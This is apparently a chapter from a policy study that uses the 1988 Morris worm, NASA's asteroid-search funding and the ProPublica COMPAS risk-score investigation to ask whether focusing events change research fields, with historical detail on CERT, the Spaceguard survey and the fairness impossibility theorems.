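According to the appeals court that later upheld Morris's conviction, the worm checked whether a computer already had a copy and normally did not add another if it did. Administrators could have blocked the worm by making their machines falsely report a copy, so Morris had it copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often it would reach the same machine, and the copies piled up until the computers could do little besides run them. Dark Reading's *The Morris Worm Turns 30* attributes the excess copying to an apparent bug in the check, but by the court's account the mistake was the one-in-seven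 rate Morris chose. Nobody had intended an outage, which makes the worm a possible parallel to the AI agent break-ins of 2026.

When Morris realised what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was too congested to deliver it in time. Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, reports that one warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away. Programmers at Berkeley found a fix for the mail program before dawn on Thursday and one for fingerd by that night. By Friday evening most sites had removed the worm.

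Nobody counted the computers that the Morris worm infected. Nearly every account says it infected 6,000 of the 60,000 on the internet, a figure the General Accounting Office traced to press reports. Reporters had apparently taken an estimate that the worm infected a tenth of the machines at MIT and applied it to the whole network, but the proportion of vulnerable machines varied from site to site. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found the worm on six of its 825 unclassified computers. A Harvard researcher who surveyed users over the internet estimated a total of 1,000 to 3,000, which is probably the better figure because he asked people at more than one site.

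Estimates of the cost are even less reliable. Virus Bulletin, a trade magazine, reported in 1990 that an industry association had claimed $96 million, a figure that Cornell's commission of inquiry dismissed as self-serving. The magazine described Spafford's estimate of $200,000 as realistic. But two laboratories, LLNL and NASA's Ames Research Center, together put their losses at $172,500, mostly in staff time, so the true total was probably higher than Spafford's. The worm destroyed no files, but experts told GAO that with a few changes it could have erased them, or stayed hidden for weeks while it altered them.

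### Two weeks to a response team

On 8 November the NSA's computer security centre held a meeting of more than 75 researchers and administrators to work out what had happened. Their complaints were mostly about organisation. People who found the worm hadn't known whom to tell. Several groups had done the same analysis separately, and researchers at one national laboratory had received conflicting instructions for repairing their machines. Many sites had disconnected from the internet to protect themselves, which also cut them off from the fixes.

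The participants recommended a coordination centre, a response team and a bank of telephone lines to use if the network failed. Their recommendations survive among the papers of the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988). In them, the participants credited the "computer science old boy network", not government staff, with beating the worm. Any official body would need the trust of these people.

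DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had created the network from which the internet grew. Two of its scientists, William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, had spent three days helping the universities check and distribute their fixes. Six days later they sent the head of DARPA a confidential memo proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team", with staff on duty around the clock.

DARPA acted on the idea but did not use the name. Claims Journal (2015) reports that on 14 November Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director for research, ran into Larry Druffel, head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and they agreed to start the team there. DARPA already sponsored the institute, so it did not have to create a new organisation. Claims Journal dates the public announcement to 6 December, but a surviving copy of DARPA's press release (1988) is dated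 13 December.

A Pentagon review team also met on 14 November. It wanted a national centre under the NSA and NIST, with technical help from DARPA, and treated the team DARPA was already building in Pittsburgh as a prototype. There is no sign that anyone had promoted such a team before the worm, so this case differs from Kingdon's usual pattern, in which a solution is already available when a problem arises. Scherlis and Squires devised their solution in a week, based on what they had just seen go wrong.

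CERT's duties were modest. GAO lists three: coordinating the response to emergencies, handling information about vulnerabilities and their fixes, and giving internet users a place to discuss prevention. It had a staff of five, with more than a hundred specialists on call. It could make recommendations but could not enforce them. DARPA expected to fund it for three to five years, until others saw its value. Neither GAO's list nor the press release mentions funding research, though CERT later did research of its own.

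More intrusions soon showed why coordination was useful. In November and December 1988, intruders broke into several sites, including LLNL and the research company Mitre, through a hole in a file-transfer program. Berkeley had sent out a patch in October, but the supplier of some of LLNL's computers had not yet provided its own version. Mitre's staff had fixed many of their machines but missed the one the intruders found.

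Other response teams followed, including one that the Department of Energy opened at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in February 1989. Each team had its own funding and rules, and they had trouble working together. According to FIRST, the organisation that now links them, this was still a problem in October 1989, when another worm caused a major incident on NASA and Energy Department computers. FIRST began in 1990, and by the mid-2010s it had 313 member teams in 68 countries.

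The worm had less effect on the law. GAO doubted whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 covered such programs, and members of Congress introduced two bills to make sure the law did, but neither passed. Prosecutors used the 1986 act anyway, and Morris became the first person convicted under it. He received probation, a fine and community service, and later became a professor at MIT.

### What happened to the research

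In its report, the Pentagon's review team asked the NSA and DARPA for "intensified research and development". The draft press release instead described a plan to review whether the research was needed. When the Department of Defense (1988) wrote to the Attorney General in December, its two priorities were the coordination centre and greater security awareness among users. GAO, which did most of its interviews between November 1988 and March 1989, found that DARPA, NIST and the NSA's centre all supported a good deal of security research but had no projects specifically on viruses.

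The most substantial product of these years was the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), a plan for research, engineering and policy intended to make American computers more trustworthy by the end of the century. It is unclear whether the worm prompted the study, though people often assume it did. According to the preface, DARPA requested the study in "fall 1988", which could mean before or after the worm's release on 2 November. The committee first met in May 1989, and Squires and Scherlis are thanked in the preface for their guidance and motivation. Both men had fought the worm, which makes it more likely that the request came afterwards. However, they already worked at DARPA in October and could have requested the study then, and the preface describes a broad study of trustworthiness rather than an inquiry into one incident.

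The committee also drew on people from the older field. Willis Ware, who had led the 1970 task force, was a member, and the elder Robert Morris was one of the officials who gave it information.

The committee found that security specialists had begun to influence practice inside organisations, but were held back because managers and the public didn't understand the risks. Even two years after the Morris worm, customers rarely insisted on secure products, so manufacturers had little reason to make them. In 1997 Spafford wrote that few of the committee's recommendations had led to action.

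He also counted three university centres dedicated to computer security in the United States in mid-1996. A fourth opened that November. In the previous five years American and Canadian universities had awarded about 5,500 doctorates in computing. Sixteen were for security research at these four centres, and only three of the sixteen graduates went into academic careers. Companies were offering new PhDs almost $100,000 a year, compared with about $68,000 for an assistant professor. Graduates also believed that journals and tenure committees favoured abstract theory over practical work.

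Spafford directed one of the centres and was asking for money, and his count leaves out security doctorates from other universities. But even ten times his number would be less than 3 percent of the total, so the field was still tiny eight years after the worm. It is unclear whether it had grown since the worm, because there is no equivalent count for the years before 1988.

Later official reports suggest that change was slow. The National Research Council (1998) noted that a subject once confined to technical literature was now on front pages and before Congress. In 2005 a presidential advisory committee, PITAC, still found relatively little support for fundamental research on civilian computer security. It asked for another $90 million a year for the National Science Foundation and wanted to double the number of researchers by the end of the decade.

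### A new field or a new institution?

Some of the people involved remember the worm as a turning point for the field. Scherlis calls it the moment "when scale overtook trust". Most early internet users were colleagues who knew each other, but by 1988 there were too many users for personal trust to be enough protection. Spafford recalled on the twentieth anniversary that many people had suddenly realised they needed a more practical approach, because the old models assumed a large central computer under tight control.

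Spafford was more restrained fifteen years later. In *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023), an essay for CERIAS, his research centre at Purdue, he says that security research in 1988 was mainly about cryptography, proofs that programs were correct, and hidden channels through which secrets could leak. The worm showed that this focus was too narrow, but only later attacks convinced people. Until the late 1990s, many academics considered security a matter of careful housekeeping and not a proper field of study. Spafford heard that this view came up when Purdue was considering him for tenure. The first degree programme in the subject, also at Purdue, did not open until 2000.

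Both recollections can be true if the worm led a small group to change direction while most of their colleagues stayed unconvinced. Spafford built his career on the subject, and others may have done the same. But his tenure story and his figures from the 1990s are hard to reconcile with the idea that the worm made security research respectable.

*Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history of response teams, offers a reason why the institution grew so much faster than the field. The teams did maintenance work, repairing an insecure network and persuading people to follow good practice. Most of this work produced no new knowledge, and the teams were largely separate from security researchers. A late-1990s guide to starting a team said that technical experience was desirable but that willingness to follow procedures mattered far more.

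That was a reasonable response, because the worm had shown that sites needed someone to call and needed to install patches, though neither need raised much of a research question. Spafford argued in 1997 that education and research tend to follow demand, and for most of this period the demand came from the military. Once companies began to do business over the internet, researchers turned to firewalls and to cryptography for electronic payments. The growth of commerce explains the field's later expansion better than the worm does, since most students of the late 1990s would have known the worm only from textbooks.

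### The five test questions

1. What existed before? There were eighteen years of defence research, a yearly symposium, official criteria and a federal law. Hardly any of it was designed for an open network of universities, and nobody was responsible for handling an emergency there.

2. What did the event reveal? It revealed little about the individual flaws. Anderson had described buffer overflows in 1972, and Morris's own father had co-written a paper in 1979 on how easy it was to guess Unix passwords. The speed at which a worm could cross the internet was new even to specialists, and so was the discovery that nobody knew whom to call. For the public almost everything was new: Steven Bellovin, another security researcher, told Computerwoche that most people had never heard the word "internet" before.

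3. What changed within two years? The main channel was institutions: CERT within two weeks, the Energy Department's team within three months and FIRST in 1990. CERT brought some new money and a few new jobs, but for response work. *Computers at Risk* first appeared in December 1990, a month outside the limit, and its link to the worm is likely but not certain. There is no sign of a new research programme.

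4. What would have happened without it? The internet had grown from about 50 networks to more than 500 in five years, and intruders were already at work on it. The break-ins of late 1988 or the worm of October 1989 would probably have led to a response team within a year or two. It might well have been a different kind of team, since the Pentagon's reviewers preferred to put the NSA and NIST in charge.

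5. Did the field move, or only policy? Mostly neither did. The worm's main effect was on how people ran the network. It encouraged a few researchers to work on practical security, but the subject did not gain general academic acceptance for about another decade, after more attacks and the arrival of commercial demand.

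## Asteroid impacts, 1980 to 2016

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and three colleagues proposed that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs. They had found a thin layer of clay, as old as the extinction, that was unusually rich in iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but more plentiful in meteorites. They suggested that the impact threw up enough dust to darken the whole planet.

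In 1941 the astronomer Fletcher Watson had already estimated how often asteroids strike the Earth, using the first three found on nearby orbits. But NASA dates serious scientific attention from Alvarez's paper. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) gives more credit to the discovery, in the late 1980s, of the Chicxulub crater in Mexico, which is about 200 kilometres wide and the same age as the extinction. The crater greatly strengthened Alvarez's case, but in 1981 NASA had already held a workshop on the consequences of impacts, so the interest came before the discovery.

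That workshop had little effect. The public did not hear of its conclusions until 1989, when the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison summarised them in a book. Meanwhile, a few teams with small telescopes looked for near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets whose orbits pass close to Earth's. Team members complained of a "giggle factor", the laughter they met when they raised the subject. Official documents contain clearer evidence of neglect than of mockery. In *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, Morrison (2002) told a House subcommittee that ten years earlier there had been "very little recognition or support" outside the committee.

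The subject was easy to laugh at because hardly anyone, and perhaps nobody, had died in an impact in recorded history, so the case for worrying rested on arithmetic. *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids* (Chapman 1998) put an American's chance of dying in an impact at 1 in 20,000, the same as in an airliner crash. The figure is that high because an asteroid a mile wide could kill billions. If one hits every 300,000 years and kills a quarter of humanity, each person has a 1 in 1.2 million chance of dying that way in any given year, or about 1 in 17,000 over seventy years. The result depends heavily on both guesses, and there were too few deaths, if any, to check it against.

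### What Congress had asked for before 1994

In 1989 an asteroid later named Asclepius passed close to the Earth. In response, the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics recommended studies of how to find such objects and stop them, and took the idea to the House science committee.

In September 1990 the House called it "imperative" to find Earth-crossing asteroids much faster, and directed NASA to hold two workshops, one to design a search and the other to study ways to deflect or destroy an asteroid. The request came nearly four years before a comet hit Jupiter, but it included no target for the search and no mention of money for telescopes.

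The search workshop, which Morrison chaired, had 24 members from four continents. Its report, NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey*, came out in January 1992 and took its name from a novel by Arthur C. Clarke. It concentrated on objects more than a kilometre wide because one measuring one or two kilometres could throw enough dust into the stratosphere to ruin harvests worldwide, whereas smaller ones can devastate a region. The workshop estimated that about 2,000 objects were more than a kilometre wide, and astronomers knew of fewer than 10 percent of them.

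The plan called for six telescopes with mirrors 2.5 metres wide. They would scan a large part of the sky each month, and software would pick out anything that moved against the stars. Astronomers can calculate an object's orbit from repeated sightings and project it forward for a century or more. An asteroid usually passes the Earth many times before it hits, so the search would normally give decades of warning. The workshop calculated that the network would find 91 percent of the large asteroids in 25 years. At the 1992 discovery rate, this would have taken centuries.

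The telescopes and a coordination centre would cost about $50 million, plus roughly $10 million a year to run, and other countries would pay at least half. NASA had a year-by-year schedule for its share, starting at $3 million in fiscal 1993 and peaking at $8 million. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream already contained a finished solution. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the plan in March 1993, but no survey followed. Chapman later said, "The report was filed, but little was done."

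Scientists were more receptive. The International Astronomical Union endorsed searches for near-Earth objects in 1991 and set up a working group on them. Researchers held conferences on the hazard in Arizona and Sicily in 1993, and *Nature* published Chapman and Morrison's risk analysis early in 1994. The subject had few researchers and very little money, but leading journals and international bodies already recognized it.

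### The comet that hit Jupiter

In July 1994 the fragments of Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter. Astronomers had predicted the collision and observed it with telescopes around the world. The impacts released energy equivalent to millions of megatons of TNT and left dark clouds about as large as the Earth. Eugene Shoemaker, the geologist who had led the 1981 workshop, was one of the comet's discoverers.

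That same month the House science committee directed NASA to catalogue every comet and asteroid over a kilometre wide that crosses the Earth's orbit, "to the extent practicable" and within ten years. It also asked for a plan, which *The Near-Earth Objects Survey Workgroup Report* (Shoemaker, Boyarchuk and colleagues) supplied in 1995. The report links the committee's request to widespread public interest in the comet.

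The committee could act this fast because the 1992 report had already set the one-kilometre limit and said that a survey could find most of the objects within a decade. Without the report, the committee would have had little to ask for except another study of the danger.

But the committee's direction did not provide any funding. Shoemaker and colleagues found that NASA was spending about $1 million a year on searches, enough to find only a quarter of the large objects in ten years. They proposed a cheaper survey, using two new telescopes, that would cost $24 million over five years. The saving came from better electronic light detectors, which the Air Force had paid to develop.

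NASA did not fund this plan either. At a House hearing in May 1998, almost four years after the impacts, the subcommittee's chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, complained that the agency could find $50 million to send pictures of the Earth into people's living rooms but not a few million to search for asteroids. According to a NASA memo on the hearing, *Asteroids* (1998), another member, Ralph Hall, asked whether there had to be a calamity before anyone took something seriously.

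NASA's witness, Carl Pilcher, said the agency was committed to finding 90 percent of the objects over a kilometre within a decade and had doubled its search budget to $3 million. That was still less than the $4.3 million Shoemaker's group wanted for the first year. Chapman's follow-up to his testimony, *Response to Congress for an NEO Action Plan* (1998), pointed out that the money mainly covered upgrades to existing telescopes. NASA had ruled out building a new one.

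Even this modest increase is hard to attribute to the Jupiter impact. In March 1998, newspapers around the world reported that an asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, though astronomers withdrew the warning within a day. The film *Deep Impact*, about a comet on course for the Earth, was in cinemas during the hearing. A new search programme called LINEAR had just begun finding hazardous asteroids at nearly twice the rate of all other programmes combined, which made the 90 percent goal look much more achievable.

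NASA's Office of Inspector General reported in *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014) that the agency had found about 95 percent of near-Earth objects larger than a kilometre, and had done most of this work on about $4 million a year. The 862 known by 2014 imply a total of about 900, less than half the number assumed in the 1990s.

### Chelyabinsk and the budget

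On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 18 metres wide exploded some 23 kilometres above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The blast, equal to about 30 atomic bombs, blew out windows and injured more than 1,000 people.

Nobody saw the Chelyabinsk object coming, and it was far too small to be a target of either search Congress had asked for. The first search was for objects at least a kilometre across. In 2005 Congress lowered the limit to 140 metres and set a goal of finding 90 percent of those objects by 2020.

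The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology held a hearing a month later. Its chairman, Lamar Smith, stressed that the object "wasn't tracked at all", according to the committee. In *Prepared Statement By NASA Administrator Bolden at a House Hearing*, Bolden defended work already under way, calling the event a "stark reminder" of why the agency had paid attention to near-Earth objects for years.

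By fiscal 2016 NASA had $50 million for this work, about fifty times what it had spent on searches in 1995, before inflation.

| Period | Approximate NASA spending per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $1 million | Shoemaker and colleagues |
| 1998 | $3 million | *Asteroids* |
| 2002–2009 | $4 million | NASA Office of Inspector General |
| 2011–2013 | $20 million | NASA Office of Inspector General |
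| 2014 | $40 million | NASA Office of Inspector General |
| 2016 | $50 million | NASA |

The early figures cover only searches and the later ones cover the whole programme, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the order of events is clear. The budget had already grown fivefold before Chelyabinsk, and no famous impact came just before that increase. The increase followed the 2005 law, the National Research Council's 2010 finding that NASA lacked the resources to comply with it, and a June 2010 White House space policy directing NASA to track near-Earth objects.

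The doubling in fiscal 2014 fits Chelyabinsk better, since that budget year began less than eight months after the explosion. But Space.com's *NASA Asteroid Search Program Needs More Structure, Audit Finds* describes the increase as part of NASA's Asteroid Initiative. President Obama wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid, and NASA needed to find a small one that it could tow into orbit around the Moon for them to visit. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG* similarly attributes the growth since 2009 to the asteroid mission and the 140-metre target. Chelyabinsk probably made the money easier to defend, but neither account treats it as the cause.

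NASA announced the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *NASA Office to Coordinate Asteroid Detection, Hazard Mitigation* (2016) describes it as a formal version of the existing programme. Engadget's *NASA forms planetary task force against asteroid threats* (2016) traces the proposal to 2010.

In 2014 the auditors had found one official running the whole programme from headquarters with no staff, and NASA had agreed to formalise it. The audit explains the creation of the office more directly than the Chelyabinsk explosion three years before it. Still, when NASA announced the office, its science chief, John Grunsfeld, cited the "Chelyabinsk super-fireball" as a reason to stay vigilant, according to Entrepreneur's *NASA's New Office Will Try to Protect Us From Death by Asteroid*.

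### Demonstration and damage

The Jupiter impacts, like ChatGPT in 2022, demonstrated that a danger was possible, whereas Chelyabinsk caused actual damage. A demonstration can silence people who say that such things don't happen, or happened only in the age of the dinosaurs. But it doesn't settle whether the danger is likely or urgent enough to spend money on, and officials don't have to explain why people got hurt.

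An event that does damage creates more pressure for funding because it has victims and someone in authority has to answer for it. But it also directs attention to whatever caused the damage. The Chelyabinsk explosion drew attention to objects large enough to break windows, whereas the original survey was justified by calculations about much larger objects that could end civilisation. This did little harm in 2013 because NASA had already found nearly all the large ones. If the explosion had happened in 1990, it might have led Congress to fund a different and less useful search.

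The 1994 comet impact on Jupiter and the 2013 Chelyabinsk explosion are weak evidence that damage attracts more money than a demonstration of the danger. Spending rose much more after Chelyabinsk, but by then NASA had a legal target for finding asteroids, a programme five times its former size and a president who wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid. In 1994 it had only a report and about $1 million a year.

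### The five test questions

1. What existed before? By July 1994 there were fourteen years of research since Alvarez's paper, a request from the House, two NASA workshops and a costed plan. The plan lacked only a buyer. Before Chelyabinsk there was a working programme with a legal target and $20 million a year.

2. What did the event reveal? Specialists already knew from craters that large impacts happen, but they had never watched one. For the public, Jupiter moved the danger from prehistory to the present. Chelyabinsk showed that an object far below the official size limits could injure a thousand people. The National Research Council had already recommended in 2010 that NASA look for objects as small as 30 to 50 metres, but even that would have left this one out.

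3. What changed within two years? After Jupiter, Congress set a target with a deadline and NASA got a revised plan, but there is no sign of significant new money by July 1996. After Chelyabinsk the budget doubled, though the explosion was at most one of the causes. The 2016 office falls outside the limit.

4. What would have happened without it? Without the comet, the House committee would probably have set a similar target, since it had been pressing NASA since 1990, but perhaps a few years later. Without Chelyabinsk, the asteroid mission would still have needed a bigger search.

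5. Did the field move, or only policy? The field's standing improved mostly before 1994, because of Alvarez's paper, the crater and the risk analysis. Jupiter changed what Congress asked for. The research itself grew later, as better detectors and steady funding raised the number of known near-Earth objects from fewer than 500 in 1998 to more than 11,000 in 2014. A harmless event did raise the priority of a neglected concern, but it took almost four years for NASA to adopt the target as its own.

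## The COMPAS investigation and fairness in machine learning, 2011 to 2021

In May 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported that a risk score used in courts across the country was biased against Black people. The score, COMPAS, estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Northpointe, the company that sells it, denied the bias. By that autumn, computer scientists had proved that the two sides relied on definitions of fairness that can almost never both be met. Within two years, research on fairness in machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) grew from a small workshop into its own conference.

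The investigation is an unusual focusing event. Journalists planned it, so it was not sudden in Birkland's sense. The harm fell on a definable group, but it had built up over years, and as with the ozone hole, someone had to measure it before anyone could react. In Kingdon's terms, it was an indicator (a pair of error rates) that became a symbol. Unlike Farman's group, which had kept its raw readings to itself, ProPublica put its data online for anyone to download.

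### Fairness research before the story

Researchers had been working on discrimination by software for at least eight years before the COMPAS investigation. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, lists papers from 2008 and 2009 among the field's seminal works. These early papers came out of data mining, the search for patterns in large databases.

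In 2011 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and four colleagues published "Fairness Through Awareness", which defined fairness as treating similar people similarly. Their method needs a measure of how much two people differ for the purpose at hand, and the treatment of those two people may differ by no more than that. They also explained that statistical parity, which means giving two groups equal shares of favourable decisions, isn't enough, because a company could achieve it by deliberately choosing the least suitable members of one group. The first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) followed in 2014.

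Criminologists had been studying risk scores separately. In 2013 Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 tools used in the United States and found that most had been evaluated in only one or two American studies, often by the people who had built the tool. Desmarais told ProPublica that she could find no substantial body of work on whether the scores were racially biased.

At least one small study came before ProPublica's. In 2006 Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army examined how the LSI-R, a rival to COMPAS, had scored 532 men in a work-release programme. It had wrongly classed 42.7 percent of the African Americans as high risk, against 27.7 percent of the whites. Whiteacre urged prisons and jails to check their own scores with a simple table of right and wrong predictions. ProPublica used the same kind of table ten years later and found a similar gap. Judging by what Desmarais said,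 few researchers had followed Whiteacre's advice in the meantime.

As Attorney General, Eric Holder had asked the US Sentencing Commission to study bias in risk scores, but the commission told ProPublica that it was not doing so.

### What ProPublica measured

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Defendants answer some of its 137 questions, and staff fill in others from criminal records. The software then produces several scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of reoffending. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. It does not publish the calculation. The company, now called equivant, later said in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and are not used to calculate the risk score.

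ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a methods article that accompanied the story, explains how the reporters tested the algorithm. They chose Broward County, Florida, because it was large, used COMPAS to help decide whom to release before trial, and was subject to strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept only the 11,757 people who were scored before trial.

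ProPublica's reporters then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75 percent of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted people as reoffending if they were booked into jail for a new offence within two years, and ignored traffic tickets. The comparison that made headlines included only the 7,214 people with two full years of records. It counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

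| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of "higher risk" who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS had rated higher risk, was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom COMPAS had rated low risk, was higher for white defendants. In a separate statistical model that held prior crimes, later reoffending, age and gender constant, Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score.

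COMPAS was also not very accurate for anyone. ProPublica found that if one reoffender and one non-reoffender were picked at random, the reoffender would have the higher score about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

### The company's reply and an outside critique

equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The company's case rested on the last row of the table. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely this person is to reoffend, and the answer was about the same for both races. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) puts the disagreement well: the two sides did not differ over how the tool performed, only over what fairness requires of it.

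ProPublica agreed with Northpointe that about 60 percent of the people rated higher risk had reoffended, whatever their race, but said the other 40 percent of predictions were wrong in a way that hurt Black defendants. Northpointe had also checked the reporters' calculations. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica admitted one mistake, which affected four of 10,985 defendants and didn't change the results.

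In September 2016 three criminal justice researchers joined in. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reanalysed the published data and made five criticisms:

- Northpointe had designed the reoffending scale for people on probation or parole, and ProPublica tested it on people awaiting trial.
- COMPAS gives probabilities in three bands, and ProPublica reduced them to a yes-or-no prediction.
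- A higher average score for one group does not prove bias if that group reoffends more often.
- Psychologists and educators have accepted standards for testing bias, which ProPublica did not use.
- ProPublica overstated its results, treating one finding as meaningful when it had just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

They followed those standards in their own analysis and concluded that there was no sign of bias. Black and white defendants in the same band reoffended at similar rates: 35 and 29 percent in the low band, 56 and 53 percent in the medium band, and 75 and 73 percent in the high band. COMPAS also ranked defendants about equally well within each race.

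Several of these points are fair, especially the third and the fifth. The first is as much a criticism of Broward County, which used the scale on people awaiting trial, as of ProPublica. The second doesn't help COMPAS. When Flores and colleagues counted only high scores as "high risk", the false positive rates fell to 14 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, so the ratio between them grew. ProPublica had already run the same analysis and found almost the same result.

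The three disclosed no tie to Northpointe and said they were not advocating for COMPAS, but they were not neutral about risk scores in general. Lowenkamp worked for the administrative office of the federal courts, which had developed its own risk score, and he had co-written a study concluding that the score was not biased. The three feared that one alarming story would send courts back to unaided human judgment, which decades of studies had found less accurate, and ruin a rare chance to reduce the prison population.

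### How both sides could be right

ProPublica and Northpointe were reading the same table in different directions. ProPublica started with the people who had not reoffended and asked how many of them COMPAS had flagged. Northpointe started with the people COMPAS had flagged and asked how many of them reoffended. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that one equation links the two answers:

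FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the proportion of a group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the proportion of flagged people who reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

The equation follows from the definitions of its terms. Reoffenders make up a share p of the group, and the score flags a fraction 1−FNR of them, so correct flags amount to p(1−FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the wrong flags as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1−p gives them as a share of the people who did not reoffend.

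Suppose a score has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The score flags 350 of them, and because only 60 percent of its flags are correct, it also flags about 233 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 47 percent. In the second group, 400 people reoffend. The score flags 280 of them and about 187 of the 600 who do not reoffend, or 31 percent. The score meets Northpointe's standard because its positive predictive value is the same in both groups, but it fails ProPublica's because its false positive rate is much higher in the first group.

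In the Broward data, the base rates of recidivism were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. Because these rates differ, any score with the same positive predictive value (PPV) for both groups must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both, however the software is adjusted.

However, the base rates alone don't determine the size of the gap, so a better score could narrow it even if it could not remove it. COMPAS missed 48 percent of white reoffenders but only 28 percent of Black reoffenders. If it had missed 28 percent in both groups and its PPV had not changed, the white false positive rate would have been about 32 percent according to the equation, closer to the Black rate of 45 percent.

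In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for scores that are probabilities instead of yes-or-no flags. They set out three conditions. The first, calibration within groups, requires that if people are given a 30 percent chance of reoffending, for example, about 30 percent of those in each group reoffend. The second requires that people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for people who do reoffend.

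They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the base rates are equal. The reasoning is short. Calibration means that the average score in a group equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of the people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. Then

(1−p)x + py = p, so (1−p)x = p(1−y)

The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. For given values of x and y, only one p can satisfy the equation, unless x is 0 and y is 1, in which case the score makes no mistakes. When the base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions by giving everybody the same number. Such a score is fair but useless, though better solutions may exist.

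Even roughly meeting the three conditions requires nearly perfect predictions or nearly equal base rates across groups. Kleinberg and colleagues add that the theorem applies to human judges as much as to software, so abandoning COMPAS would not remove the conflict.

Neither proof establishes which kind of fairness matters more, but Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates can lead to unequal sentences. She considers a simple policy in which low-risk defendants get one sentence and high-risk defendants get a longer one. The average difference in sentence length between two groups of non-reoffenders is then the gap between the two sentences times the gap between the groups' false positive rates. If the sentences were ten months apart and the false positive rates were those of Broward County, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about two months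 more on average than white defendants.

The philosopher Long (2020), however, argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that equal false positive rates do not measure fairness at all. One reason for doubt is that the rate depends on who else is in the group. If police began arresting many Black people who posed almost no risk, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall, even though nobody's score had changed and nobody was better off.

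*A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) finds both standards inappropriate for COMPAS. Researchers can observe only whom the police arrest, not who commits crimes. If officers patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, part of the gap between 51 and 39 percent reflects policing, and a score that predicts arrests equally well for both races may still overstate the danger from Black defendants. This objection seems the most serious because it undermines the numbers both sides relied on.

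### How the dispute reached researchers

ProPublica's investigation influenced research most directly through its data. Fairness researchers already had data sets, the most popular of which was Adult, drawn from the 1994 American census of income. Its usual task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, which Fabris and colleagues call contrived. The COMPAS data involved a real decision about people's liberty, a known controversy and a clear difference between two groups. Even critics of the investigation used ProPublica's files, and Flores and colleagues thanked the reporters for releasing them.

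Fabris and colleagues examined 558 articles on fairness from major conferences and workshops between 2014 and June 2021. COMPAS was the second most common data set, appearing in 81 of them. Adult appeared in 118, and German Credit, a set of bank loans from the 1970s, appeared in 35. Once a few influential papers had used a data set, researchers who wanted to compare their results with those papers had to use it too.

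In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) studied the 224 papers from the first four years of the field's main conference, now called FAccT, which first met in February 2018. Of these papers, 69 percent dealt with fairness. Among the 75 that used a ready-made data set, 13 (17.3 percent) used COMPAS. Those 13 were about 6 percent of all the papers, so most of the conference's work did not depend on ProPublica's data.

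The formal puzzle may have mattered more. Theorists could prove results about it, relax its conditions or look for ways around it without knowing anything about courts. Kleinberg was already a leading computer scientist and Mullainathan a leading economist, and their names probably made the subject look serious to other theorists. By 2020 Long could refer to "a large literature" on the trade-off, and *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) shows that the argument has continued for a decade.

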